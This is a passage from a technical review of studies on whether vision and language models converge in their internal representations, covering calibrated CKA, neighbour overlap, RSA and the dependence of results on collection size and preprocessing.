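| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
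| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes row covers only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model. Calibration greatly weakened the trend for measures that use all distances or dot products, but barely changed it for those that use neighbours.

The results for video were similar. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of a video model, VideoMAE, on 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA did not rise with model size. Neighbour overlap did, but only for the two largest video models. This suggests that a weak video model limits similarity no matter how good the language model is.

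They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this refinement of the Platonic hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. Global convergence implies local convergence, since two models that arranged all inputs identically would also give each input the same neighbours, but local convergence does not imply global convergence.

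### Agreement on neighbours but not on distances

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the distances between neighbours, using RBF CKA with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. At 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0 and, for most pairs of models, indistinguishable from chance. The wider bandwidths gave significant similarity, though it levelled off for the larger models. Gröger and colleagues infer that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

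The result at a bandwidth of 0.1 is weak evidence for this, because the kernel is probably too narrow to register most neighbours. In Koepke and colleagues' data, the nearest neighbour of an image among the 1,024 has an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in DINOv2, which is a squared distance of 0.40 for vectors of length 1. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel value is exp(−0.40/0.02), or about 2 in a billion. For captions in OpenLLaMA-3B it is far smaller. If the bandwidth applies to vectors of length 1, such a test can detect little except near-duplicates, whether or not the models agree on distances. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the kernel value for the images is 0.45, and the similarity is significant.

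Shi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fitting an increasing function to the squared distances of 136 pairs of vision and language models. Such a function would turn one model's distances into the other's if both ordered all distances identically and differed only in scale. At the median, it explained 0.04 to 0.12 per cent more of the discrepancy than a straight-line fit did. The models therefore differ in which distances are larger, as well as in how much larger they are.

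As the earlier example with four inputs showed, models can agree on the order of all distances and still have a CKA below 1. Shi and colleagues prove this for two simple models that learn which items tend to occur together, using different training objectives. With unlimited data, if the squared distances in the first are D, those in the second are

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

where t is a constant of the training objective. This function always increases, so both models give every input the same neighbours, but it flattens at large distances, so linear CKA stays below 1. In their simulations, the two models ordered the distances among eight test inputs identically in 94 of 96 pairs after about 17 billion examples, while the relative sizes of their distances still differed.

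More data may not produce agreement even when the objective is the same. The same paper reports an experiment on pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. As with XA and A⁻¹W earlier, the next layer can undo any stretching of the compressed representation. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the pairs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any sample size. With the penalty, pairs reliably reached that level from about 4,000 examples. Networks can therefore fail to converge under CKA because of how they were trained, even if they have learned the same thing about the data.

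### How much the calibration removes

All 204 pairs in Gröger and colleagues' re-test were significantly similar at the 5 per cent level, under both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models still show some global similarity after calibration, and the dispute is only about whether that similarity grows with capability.

The claim that the CKA trend "disappears" is also too strong, because correlations of 0.45 and 0.35 remain. These are hard to interpret because the 204 pairs include only 12 different language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation of up to about 0.58 in either direction could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the choice of models. On the 48 pairs with DINOv2, the RV coefficient (the same as linear CKA) fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

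The fall in the trend for debiased CKA after calibration, from 0.65 to −0.01, would be the best evidence against global convergence, but it is puzzling because calibration should hardly change the scores. The chance baseline of debiased CKA is zero at any width, and searching over layers should add less than 0.01 with this many inputs. Shi and colleagues, using a different definition of the trend, found that calibration changed it by at most 0.06 for debiased CKA. The −0.01 should not carry much weight until this discrepancy is explained.

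The table of trends does not include RSA. Spearman RSA has a flat chance baseline, so it could have tested global convergence with little need for a width correction.

### When the calibration itself changes the trend

Shi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to calibrating a maximum. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance baseline, and these may not be the layers that match best.

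Suppose the best-matching layers of a small language model and a vision model have a CKA of 0.50 and a chance baseline of 0.10, while the highest baseline of any layer pair is 0.30. The calibrated maximum is then (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.29. With a larger language model, the best-matching layers have a CKA of 0.55 and the same baseline of 0.10, but the highest baseline, from another layer pair, is now 0.45. The calibrated maximum falls to about 0.18, even though the best-matching layers are more similar than before.

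They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the 17 vision models from the original re-test. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between language model size and the highest linear CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend, raw | Trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
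| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance baseline. In the first three families, this baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006, so the trend remained.

When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed position, either halfway through each network or at the last layer, the trend kept its sign in every family. This supports their conclusion that global convergence is still an open question. But for LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that it would not. The mismatch between the best layers and the threshold therefore can't be the full explanation. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends also use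 only three model sizes each, too few for even a perfect ordering to be statistically significant.

The preparation of the activations also matters. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before computing similarity. With clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ halfway through the network were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after the average chance score was subtracted. When Shi and colleagues instead scaled every vector to length 1 without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Measures based on neighbours are therefore also sensitive to this preparation, even though width does not affect their baseline. Units with extreme activations may explain the change, as in the earlier examples from transformers.

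### How local the neighbours are

Neighbour overlap has its own difficulty, because it depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so a vision model and a language model can agree on them for lack of better candidates. With a million images, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that mentions the same make. Both matches are reasonable, but the overlap is lower because they are different.

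Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 original images and captions as queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size, the overlap stayed about the same.

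The overlap fell much less between models of the same kind. Between OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, the overlap of single nearest neighbours stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the number of inputs grew to a million. Across all the same-kind pairs tested, it fell by at most half, whereas between images and text it fell about fiftyfold. Long captions written by another model raised the overlap between images and text but did not prevent the fall.

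Shi and colleagues found much the same on another collection of images. As the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much less between vision models, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random seed. Scores for 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4 per cent of each other when both were the same share of the inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among 256.

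The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance. Neighbour overlap is comparable between studies only when k, the number of neighbours, is a similar share of the inputs. Image and text representations agree much less on very close neighbours than on the nearest 1 per cent, which is where Gröger and colleagues' "local" similarity comes from. Koepke and colleagues argue that this local similarity and the global similarity measured by CKA may both reflect the same coarse structure.

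The trend with capability also depends on this scale. It is clear for the nearest 1 per cent of inputs and somewhat weaker for the nearest 10 per cent. The trend disappeared when Koepke and colleagues searched a million inputs for ten neighbours, or the nearest 0.001 per cent. It returned when they used the nearest 1 per cent of the million.

*Structure over Geometry*, by You and colleagues (2026), argues from a different kind of evidence that convergence is also global. According to Shi and colleagues, it compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all inputs using the smallest total length of links, and finds that the trees of different models become more alike as the models grow. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In Shi and colleagues' data, these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees shared, so most of the overlap between trees repeats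 the overlap between single nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

### Newer models, captions and other kinds of data

By 2026, researchers could test the Platonic hypothesis's prediction about future models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original procedure with 55 language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, those that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark did not continue the earlier trend. Their similarity to DINOv2 levelled off, and a line fitted to the older models predicted that similarity less accurately than the new models' average did.

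When capability was measured by text prediction or HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the neighbour-overlap trend partly continued, but calibrated CKA and RSA again did not follow it. Gröger and colleagues' trend table lacked this comparison with RSA, although the comparison tests only whether newer models continue an earlier trend. The vision models in this test did not improve along with the language models, so they may have limited the similarity. The result counts against the prediction that better language models keep becoming more like existing vision models, but it does not rule out convergence if both improve.

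The trend was also weaker for other kinds of data. On 1,024 inputs, the similarity of language models to a video model rose slightly with capability, and their similarity to an audio model hardly rose. The short audio captions may have kept the similarity to the audio model low.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a caption never contains everything in an image, so we shouldn't expect complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues had anticipated this limit. Koepke and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with captions of different lengths. Longer captions raised the similarity between vision and language models, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words and remained below the similarity between two vision models. They thank Phillip Isola, who helped propose the original hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements openly, but they do not set out his side of the argument.

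### Claims that rest on one measure

On the ImageNet photographs, CKA alone could suggest that vision and language models have nearly converged, while RSA alone could suggest that they are about halfway to converging. Koepke and colleagues divided the calibrated similarity between the two kinds of model by the similarity between vision models. The result was 83 to 92 per cent for linear CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent for Spearman RSA on cosine distances.

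Both results come from the same activations. Three principal directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, and vision and language models were similar along them. The RSA score between the models was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Adding the smaller directions brought each model's scores closer to those from its own full representation, so these directions were not noise.

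Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on details, but their figures only partly fit that description. RSA computed separately within each category of photographs reached 77 to 85 per cent of the value for vision models, a higher percentage than for the whole collection. The low overall score may therefore have more to do with how the categories relate to one another than with details inside each category.

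A rising score on one measure is thus evidence of convergence only in the property that measure compares. Higher neighbour overlap with ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs supports a claim about coarse neighbourhoods, and higher uncorrected CKA may support no claim about the models. A claim that representations as a whole are converging would require the same trend in debiased CKA and in RSA, at layers chosen in advance, and in neighbour overlap for larger collections of inputs. No published test described here meets all these conditions.

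Inferring a shared model of reality from similar representations requires a separate argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a strong enough criterion for what a representation is about, so a spurious correlation could be mistaken for genuine representation. Even similarity that remains after every correction could have a more ordinary cause, since, as Koepke and colleagues point out, models trained on overlapping internet data would be expected to agree on broad categories.
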